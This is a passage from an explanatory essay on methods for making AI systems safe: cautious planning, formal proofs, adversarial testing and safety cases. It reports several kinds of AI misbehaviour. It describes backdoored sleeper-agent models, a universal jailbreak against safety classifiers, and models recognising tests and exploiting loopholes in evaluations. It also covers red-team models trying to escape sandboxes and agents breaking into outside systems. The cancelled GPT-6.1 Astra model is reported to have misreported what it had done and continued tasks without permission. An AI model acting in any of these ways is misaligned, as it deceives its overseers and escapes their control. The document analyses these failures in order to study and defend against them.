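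Suppose a recommender creates a situation that no human editor has faced. The editors would never publish an empty feed there, but the learned model, lacking data on such situations, gives an empty feed a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the recommender then always publishes an empty feed, its divergence D from the learned model is ln(1,000), or about 6.9, which a penalty may easily permit. Its divergence from the real editors is infinite. The recommender can therefore depart further from what the editors would do by seeking out situations that the model's data doesn't cover.

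The same problem weakens the quantilizer's bound. In the earlier example, the bound limited serious harm to ten times the editors' rate, or one feed in 10,000. If the learned model produces harmful feeds once in 1,000, the bound rises to one in 100.

Cohen and colleagues say that current systems were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, though an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the failure could matter in practice. They propose applying worst-case planning to the reference policy itself. The system considers several plausible models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The remaining probability is the chance that it asks for help instead. The design is theoretical, and it brings people back into the process.

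### What caution gives up

If the set of possible objectives is wide enough, the best worst-case plan can be to do nothing, as in the recommender with unrestricted weights. Even a useful planner misses good options that are unfamiliar, such as the gold that the robot in Lavaland would have avoided.

In the earlier route example, the worst-case planner takes the detour, which always scores −8. That is 2 points better than going straight if the unfamiliar cell is worth −5, and 8 points worse if it is worth +5. Whether the detour is reasonable depends on how bad the harm is. If the harmful value were −500, few people would object to the detour.

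#### An arbitrary zero can decide the choice

The loss from caution also depends on how designers set the zero point of each objective. Suppose action A is 2 points better than action B under one candidate objective and 1 point worse under another. The objectives specify only these differences between the two actions.

| Zero point | A's two scores | B's two scores | Best worst-case choice |
|---|---|---|---|
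| B always scores 0 | 2 and −1 | 0 and 0 | B |
| A always scores 0 | 0 and 0 | −2 and 1 | A |

In each case, the planner chooses the action at zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this happens unless the other action is better under every candidate. Setting the zero therefore amounts to choosing a default action. If the starting position always scores zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If typical training behaviour scores zero, the robot tries to repeat what it did in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

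Minimising the worst regret avoids this problem, but regret still depends on the units. A's worst regret is 1 and B's is 2, so the planner chooses A. If we multiply the second objective by 3, A's worst regret becomes 3 and the planner switches to B. Liu and colleagues fix both the zero and the unit by giving every candidate an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. This convention is clear, but it makes the reference policy the default and treats a typical variation in each objective as equally important.

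### Asking about uncertain cases

A planner that can identify where it is uncertain can ask a person instead of always taking the safe option. In the route example, if one question reveals the value of the unfamiliar cell, the robot goes straight when the cell is good and takes the detour when it is bad. The average score rises from −8 to −4, before subtracting the penalty for asking, and the worst score remains −8.

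*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions to a person. The system shows the person several possible reward functions and asks which would produce the best behaviour on a given map, choosing the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. The earlier method, active inverse reward design, used only one map. In Liampas's tests, that method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the true reward, because one map did not show the effect of every feature.

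Liampas asked the same question about several maps. In the most efficient test, the system identified the true reward after one question about ten maps, which required ten answers. When new features kept appearing, it needed about 40 answers. At first, the cautious planner's routes had about half as much variance in reward as those of a planner that maximised the average.

Caution still reduced performance while the system was learning. Some cautious planners stayed near the start and ignored the goal, which Liampas calls "blindness to success". This loss disappeared at about the same time as the ordinary planner began to behave optimally, when the system no longer needed caution. Liampas also warns that a planner that is very averse to uncertainty might choose an action known to be harmful over a good action with an uncertain reward.

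A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, and the true reward was among the candidates. The experiment therefore shows that questions can quickly narrow a set that contains the true reward, but not that they can fix a set that lacks it. If every candidate ignores the community's well-being, a person who has to choose one will make the system more confident in a wrong objective. Letting people reject all the candidates would at least reveal that something was missing.

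### Adjusting caution to observed harm

Designers can also let experience determine how cautious a system should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this without an uncertainty set of objectives. Several overseers, such as small models or simple safety checks, score each possible action and a baseline action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The penalty Δ is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

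U − λΔ,

where U is the system's own score for the action and λ is the degree of caution. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates its caution:

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss the designers will tolerate, and η controls the speed of adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, a decision with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.95, and a harmless decision lowers it by 0.05. One such harmful decision in every 20 therefore leaves λ unchanged.

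Adding up the updates over T decisions gives

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ) ÷ (ηT).

If no losses occur once λ reaches some safe level, λ can rise only slightly above that level, so the last term shrinks as T grows. For example, if λ starts at 0 and the safe level is 10, the average loss is at most about 6.1% over 1,000 decisions and 5.01% over 100,000. The result holds however situations arise, even if they change or an adversary chooses them.

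Overman and Bayati tested the method on software repairs and on text games that record ethical violations. In the software repairs, weaker overseers restrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent. The rate of violations was close to the chosen target in both settings. In the games, violations fell substantially while the reward stayed about the same.

The guarantee holds only if the system becomes safe when it is cautious enough for long enough. In practice, the baseline action must be safe, which is doubtful when that action is stopping a car on a motorway. The overseers must also score harmful actions differently from the baseline, because an action that they all score the same as the baseline receives no penalty at any λ.

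Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee covers only the long-run average of the observed loss. If a recommender harms a community over six months and nobody records it, the system counts each decision as harmless and becomes less cautious. In the example, the system could also do harm in each of its first 11 decisions before λ passed 10. That may be acceptable if the errors are minor, but not if one is irreversible. The method also retains some of the bias against unfamiliar benefits, because it penalizes an action that the overseers score far above the baseline as much as one they score equally far below it.

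### Testing whether the set is wide enough

Researchers could test whether uncertainty sets contain the true objective by recruiting, say, 100 designers and asking each to write an objective for one setting. They would build an uncertainty set from each objective, then show the designers outcomes from a new setting they had not been told about and ask which they preferred. If no candidate in a set agreed with a designer's considered choices, the set would have missed that designer's objective. If the sets included the true objective 95% of the time, as intended, they would miss about five of the 100 on average, and more than ten only about 1% of the time.

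The same experiment could measure how much caution reduces the plans' usefulness. Researchers would gradually widen the sets of objectives and record how often they included the designer's objective and how much better the designer judged the resulting plans to be than the reference policy. If the sets came to include the designer's objective reliably while the plans were still useful, this would be strong evidence for worst-case planning. If the plans became useless first, designers would need more information about people's goals before worst-case planning could help.

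When the goal is nuanced, agreement with the designers' choices would still be weaker evidence than disagreement. A set of objectives that leaves out the community's well-being can pass the test if the designers overlook it too, so researchers should also ask the people the system affects.

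## What proofs and tests can certify

The guarantees for both remedies depend on assumptions about people and objectives that nobody can fully check. Some researchers conclude that neither remedy is enough without proof that a system's behaviour meets a written specification. Others answer that nobody can write down a nuanced goal, so developers can only collect evidence from tests and use.

### Proving that behaviour meets a specification

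*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) describes the three components used in such a proof. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, either always or with a stated probability of failure.

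Suppose a controller drains a storm tank during heavy rain, and the job ends when the tank is empty. In the world model, the water level falls by 1 cm in 75% of minutes and rises by 1 cm in the other 25%. The specification is that the water never reaches the rim, and it starts 10 cm below. For the proof, we give each water level a danger score of 1/3^d, where d is the distance to the rim in centimetres. A rise of 1 cm triples the score and a fall divides it by three, so the average score after the next minute is

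0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × ⅓ = 1

times the present score. The average therefore stays at its starting value of 1/3¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. An overflow has a score of 1 and no outcome scores below zero, so the chance of an overflow is at most 1 in 59,049.

This bound covers every possible sequence of rises and falls, including those that no test would produce. The right score may take ingenuity to find but takes one line of arithmetic to check, so a very capable AI system that nobody trusts could search for the proof, and a small trusted program could check it.

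Dalrymple argues for this approach in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). A test covers only some of the situations a system can meet, and the system may fail in the others, as did the agent that kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. Only an argument that covers every situation can rule out such failures. He accepts that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that no unlucky coincidence will end in catastrophe, so he aims to prove limits on the probability of catastrophe.

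### People as finders of forgotten requirements

In Dalrymple's plan, people audit the specification instead of rating the system's behaviour during training. They watch simulated results only to find requirements they forgot. Someone watching a simulation of the storm tank might see the controller pump the water into a neighbour's cellar. They would then add a requirement about cellars, and the search for a provable plan would start again.

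The purpose is to avoid the problem Wen and colleagues measured, in which models trained for approval became better at misleading the people who approved. Dalrymple argues that this mechanism disappears if the system does not optimise for approval. But some of it could return if people reject 50 plans and accept the 51st, because they have then selected a plan with no fault they could see. That is far weaker pressure than thousands of training updates, but a capable planner might still produce a plan whose harm doesn't show up in the simulation.

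Dalrymple would specify only the absence of a catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, and leave the harder problem of specifying everything people value for later. A timer would end each task after a fixed period so that people could change course. The planner would be penalized for moving the world away from the path it would have taken without powerful AI. It would also plan for a wide range of possible human decisions, which is worst-case planning applied to the world model instead of the objective.

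### Errors that a valid proof can contain

The main objection to relying on a proof is that it doesn't cover anything its specification leaves out. The controller that floods the neighbour's cellar keeps the water below the rim, so the original proof is still valid. A proof can also mislead if its world model is wrong. If the level really rises in 40% of minutes, the same kind of calculation limits the chance of overflow to (⅔)¹⁰, or about 1 in 58, so the tank may be about a thousand times more likely to overflow than the first proof allowed.

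Supporters reply that requirements are usually much simpler than the plans that meet them, so people can check a specification even when they cannot check the plan. They add that a list of catastrophes is shorter than a list of everything people want.

A reader of Dalrymple's list challenged the second reply by citing AI-written propaganda that leaves people unable to reason. Specifying this catastrophe requires saying which arguments persuade people wrongly, and that may require a full account of human values. Dalrymple answered that the system would argue only that its plan meets the specification, and that the penalty for changing the world's path would steer it away from propaganda. The reader then asked how anyone would define that penalty, since every useful action has side effects that spread. The proof cannot cover this catastrophe until someone defines the penalty.

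Another reader doubted that anyone could check a realistic world model, because it has too many possible situations. Grouping similar situations makes the check shorter but less precise. Dalrymple replied that grouping can still give a correct bound in a finite time. If the bound is too loose to justify using the plan, nobody uses the plan, and the project fails without doing harm. He agreed that existing methods will not scale well, and he thinks the hard part is developing a good framework for building world models. A world model for the recommender would have to predict how a community changes over months of different feeds, which nobody can do reliably now.

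### Searching for the worst input

Supporters of testing argue that a trial can reveal a failure that no specification mentions, as public use revealed ChatGPT's flattery. Testing can also begin today, whereas nobody has produced a proof of this kind for a general-purpose language model.

Ordinary tests mostly contain ordinary situations, so they can miss the worst failures, which may be rare. In adversarial training, a person or a second AI system deliberately searches for inputs on which the system being trained fails. The developers train the system on those inputs, and then the search begins again.

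In 2018, Christiano argued that this could make catastrophic failures extremely rare. He thought good average performance was not enough because a powerful system might do irreversible damage the first time it fails. He considered only failures in which a system uses its intelligence to do something people do not want, and set aside those caused by incompetence. An overseer much more capable than the system could plausibly recognise such a failure when shown one. The task is then to find a system that never produces an output the overseer would call catastrophic.

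Christiano also described the main difficulty. Suppose it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth failure. A year of searching finds 24 failures. If a million copies of the system are then deployed, and running them uncovers failures as efficiently as the search did, they will reach the 36th on the first day. Developers can make the search more efficient, but a reader of the argument added that they could succeed without any way of knowing it. If a search finds nothing, either no failures remain or the search may have been too weak to find them.

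One way to turn adversarial search into proof is to give the searcher more freedom than real inputs allow. Suppose a network turns its input x, which lies between 0 and 1, into two internal quantities, a and b, that both equal x. It then outputs 2a − b, which is just x. If the searcher may choose a and b separately, each between 0 and 1, it can raise the output to at most 2. If "failure" means an output above 3, even this searcher cannot cause one, which proves that no real input can. If failure means an output above 1.5, the searcher finds a false alarm, a failure that no real input can produce, and the proof does not go through. Many programs for verifying neural networks work roughly this way.

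The calculation also brings back the specification problem, because it needs a rule that defines failure for every output. For a nuanced goal, the only such rule is a person's judgement. Christiano suggested replacing the person with a slow, careful model of the overseer, but any mistakes in that model would then carry over into the proof.

#### What searchers have found

Ziegler and colleagues tested adversarial training in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022). A language model continued stories, and a filter had to block every continuation in which somebody got hurt. On ordinary stories, the filter cut the rate of such continuations from about 2.4% to 0.003% before any adversarial training, close to the lowest rate the researchers could measure. Contractors then searched for passages that fooled the filter. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time they needed to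 find one, from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it, but they could still find them.

Later work showed that searching for failures and training against them can hide bad behaviour without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. Adversarial training on prompts without the phrase stopped the bad behaviour on those prompts, but the models still misbehaved when the phrase appeared, and they became more precise at recognising it. A developer who did not know the phrase would have thought the training had fully worked.

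Testers' failure to break a safety filter doesn't prove that it can't be broken. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a model protected by an early version of Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most of a list of forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a later version to public attack for about a week, and one participant found a universal jailbreak. The later version refused fewer harmless requests, so it may have been easier to beat.

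Developers now also use AI systems to search for ways past their restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape its training environments, reach the live internet or contact agents that should be off limits. This search gets stronger as the models do. But a model may overlook the same routes as the model it stands in for, so human attackers remain a useful check.

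### What a failure-free test shows

Suppose a system completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. That rate is the 95% upper confidence limit. A higher rate is possible, but the chance of seeing no failures would then be below 5%. In general, when a large number of trials produces no failures, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

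With a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, a system that people use a million times a day would fail 300 times a day. The table shows how this figure depends on the quality of the test.

| Failure-free test | 95% upper limit | Failures per day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent trials, every failure noticed | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| The same, but judges notice only 52% of failures | 5.8 in 10,000 | 580 |
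| 100 prompts run 100 times each, where repeats always give the same result | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 3 million independent trials, every failure noticed | 1 in a million | 1 |

The 52% comes from Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which evaluators approved the other 48% of the trained model's wrong programs. If no judge can recognise some kind of harm, such as the slow decline of a community, a record showing no harm puts no upper limit on how much of that harm has occurred.

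Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. A version that fails on average 3 times in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a developer tries 20 equally flawed versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The 5% figure is valid only for a version the developer chose before seeing its results.

The limit also applies only if the system is used in situations like those tested. Suppose one use in 1,000 involves a kind of situation the tests left out, and the system fails in half of those cases. That adds 500 failures a day, and more of the same tests would never reveal them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* explains why such gaps persist. Many different models fit any finite set of examples equally well, but only some of them behave correctly on other inputs. For example, a vision model that learned to recognise insects among leaves may fail to recognise one on an unusual background.

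A system can even change the conditions it operates in. A recommender's choices alter what its users want, so a test in the first month may be a poor predictor of how it performs with the same users a year later.

A language model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem most engineers never face. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, warned that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, running more trials gives a more accurate measure of its behaviour in tests but does not show how it will behave in real use.

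A simpler problem is that tests can leave out situations, as OpenAI found in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole task records, then restored limited access. The new tests cover the failures that staff noticed.

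### Arguing from many kinds of evidence

A single test supports little, so other industries combine their evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggests safety cases as one way to do so. "Safe enough" there means the risk is not unacceptable, so someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

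Unlike a bare list of test results, this approach lets critics see which claim each result supports and which claims have no support. It also allows partial proofs. A developer could prove that a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) blocks network traffic, then use tests and expert judgement for everything the proof doesn't cover.

Combining safeguards can lower the risk a great deal, but only if they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a shared cause, such as a stolen password, disables all three one time in 1,000, they fail together at least that often. A good safety case therefore has to argue that the safeguards fail independently, as well as that each one works.

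On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company had already held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model acts as people intend.

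Much of the proposal concerns reward hacking. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists its main measures:

- people and AI agents review the training tasks for loopholes, and the graders penalise attempts to exploit them;
- developers track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which training cannot go on;
- automated graders never see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training does not reward it for hiding what it plans to do;
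- live monitors can pause a run, and records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers would review each safety case and any one of them could veto the training run. The veto matters because the people who write a safety case want to proceed and may not look hard for its weaknesses. However, all of these managers work for the developer. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, so a model could pass every step and still need a separate argument for its release.

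In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thinks the full list would be a large improvement but not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He is wary of safety arguments that answer each known risk, because the list of known risks may be incomplete. The same objection applies to written specifications. He would also count every attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even when a safeguard stops it. That would produce more evidence, since blocked attempts are probably more common than successful ones.

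#### Outside assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders a role in checking such arguments. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that the company signed on 16 November with four independent assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developers:

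1. training did not give models an incentive for subversion;
2. strong tests and deliberate attacks do not produce it;
3. models have not attempted it during internal use;
4. monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The fourth claim determines how much the second and third are worth. Suppose an assessor initially sees a 10% chance that a model engages in subversion, then finds a clean record. If monitors would have caught subversion 90% of the time, that chance falls to about 1%. If they would have caught it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 8%, so the clean record is very weak evidence.

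Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but cannot object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

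### The model that OpenAI did not release

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to exceed its authority, continuing tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said it hoped to train later models from the same base.

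The decision is good evidence that internal tests can lead a company to stop a release. These tests covered the right faults, unlike those run before the flattering GPT-4o update, and the company acted on the results at some commercial cost.

Tests give weaker evidence about models that pass than about models that fail. If a model's claimed failure rate is 1 in 10,000, twenty failures in 10,000 trials would be overwhelming evidence against the claim, but no failures would still be compatible with twice that rate. OpenAI also compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. Such a comparison can show that a model has got worse, but not that the earlier model was good enough.

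OpenAI does not claim that its tests are conclusive. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it explains that it relies heavily on sandboxes and other security during research because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxes alone.

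### Whether a general test exists yet

Rudner and Toner found in 2021 that no widely applicable test or theory could ensure that a system's behaviour matched what its designers wanted. As of December 2026, this still appears to be true. Proofs establish particular properties in particular world models, tests check sampled situations, and there is no agreed standard for how strong the evidence in an AI safety case must be.

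Kasirzadeh (2024) showed in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* why more tests would not be enough. She distinguished reliability, getting consistent measurements, from validity, measuring the intended thing. A flattery test that gives a chatbot the same score every time is reliable but not a valid measure of whether the chatbot is good for its users. She also studied companies' safety frameworks, mainly Anthropic's, and found numerical thresholds that lacked rigorous justification and assessments that relied on red-teaming, a limited method in which testers attack a system to find its faults.

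Companies and governments have begun working on common rules. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), a Greek report from September, noted that there was still no consensus on basic standards for independent evaluation. OpenAI was then calling for international standards. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that these would include shared definitions of high-quality evidence. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi.

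In October, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent evades its operator's controls during training or evaluation. The practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They should help developers contain a failure, but following them does not show whether a system is safe enough to use.

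InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report from 1 December, describes the most recent proposal. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold. At the first threshold, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal partly resembles *Take Goodhart Seriously*, which argues for limiting how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems, because nobody can tell in advance where the proxy will break down.

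OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Even if companies solved these problems, perplexity would measure only how capable a model is. A recommender's developers could use it to determine when they owe the public more evidence, but they would still need another way to find out whether the feed was good for the community.
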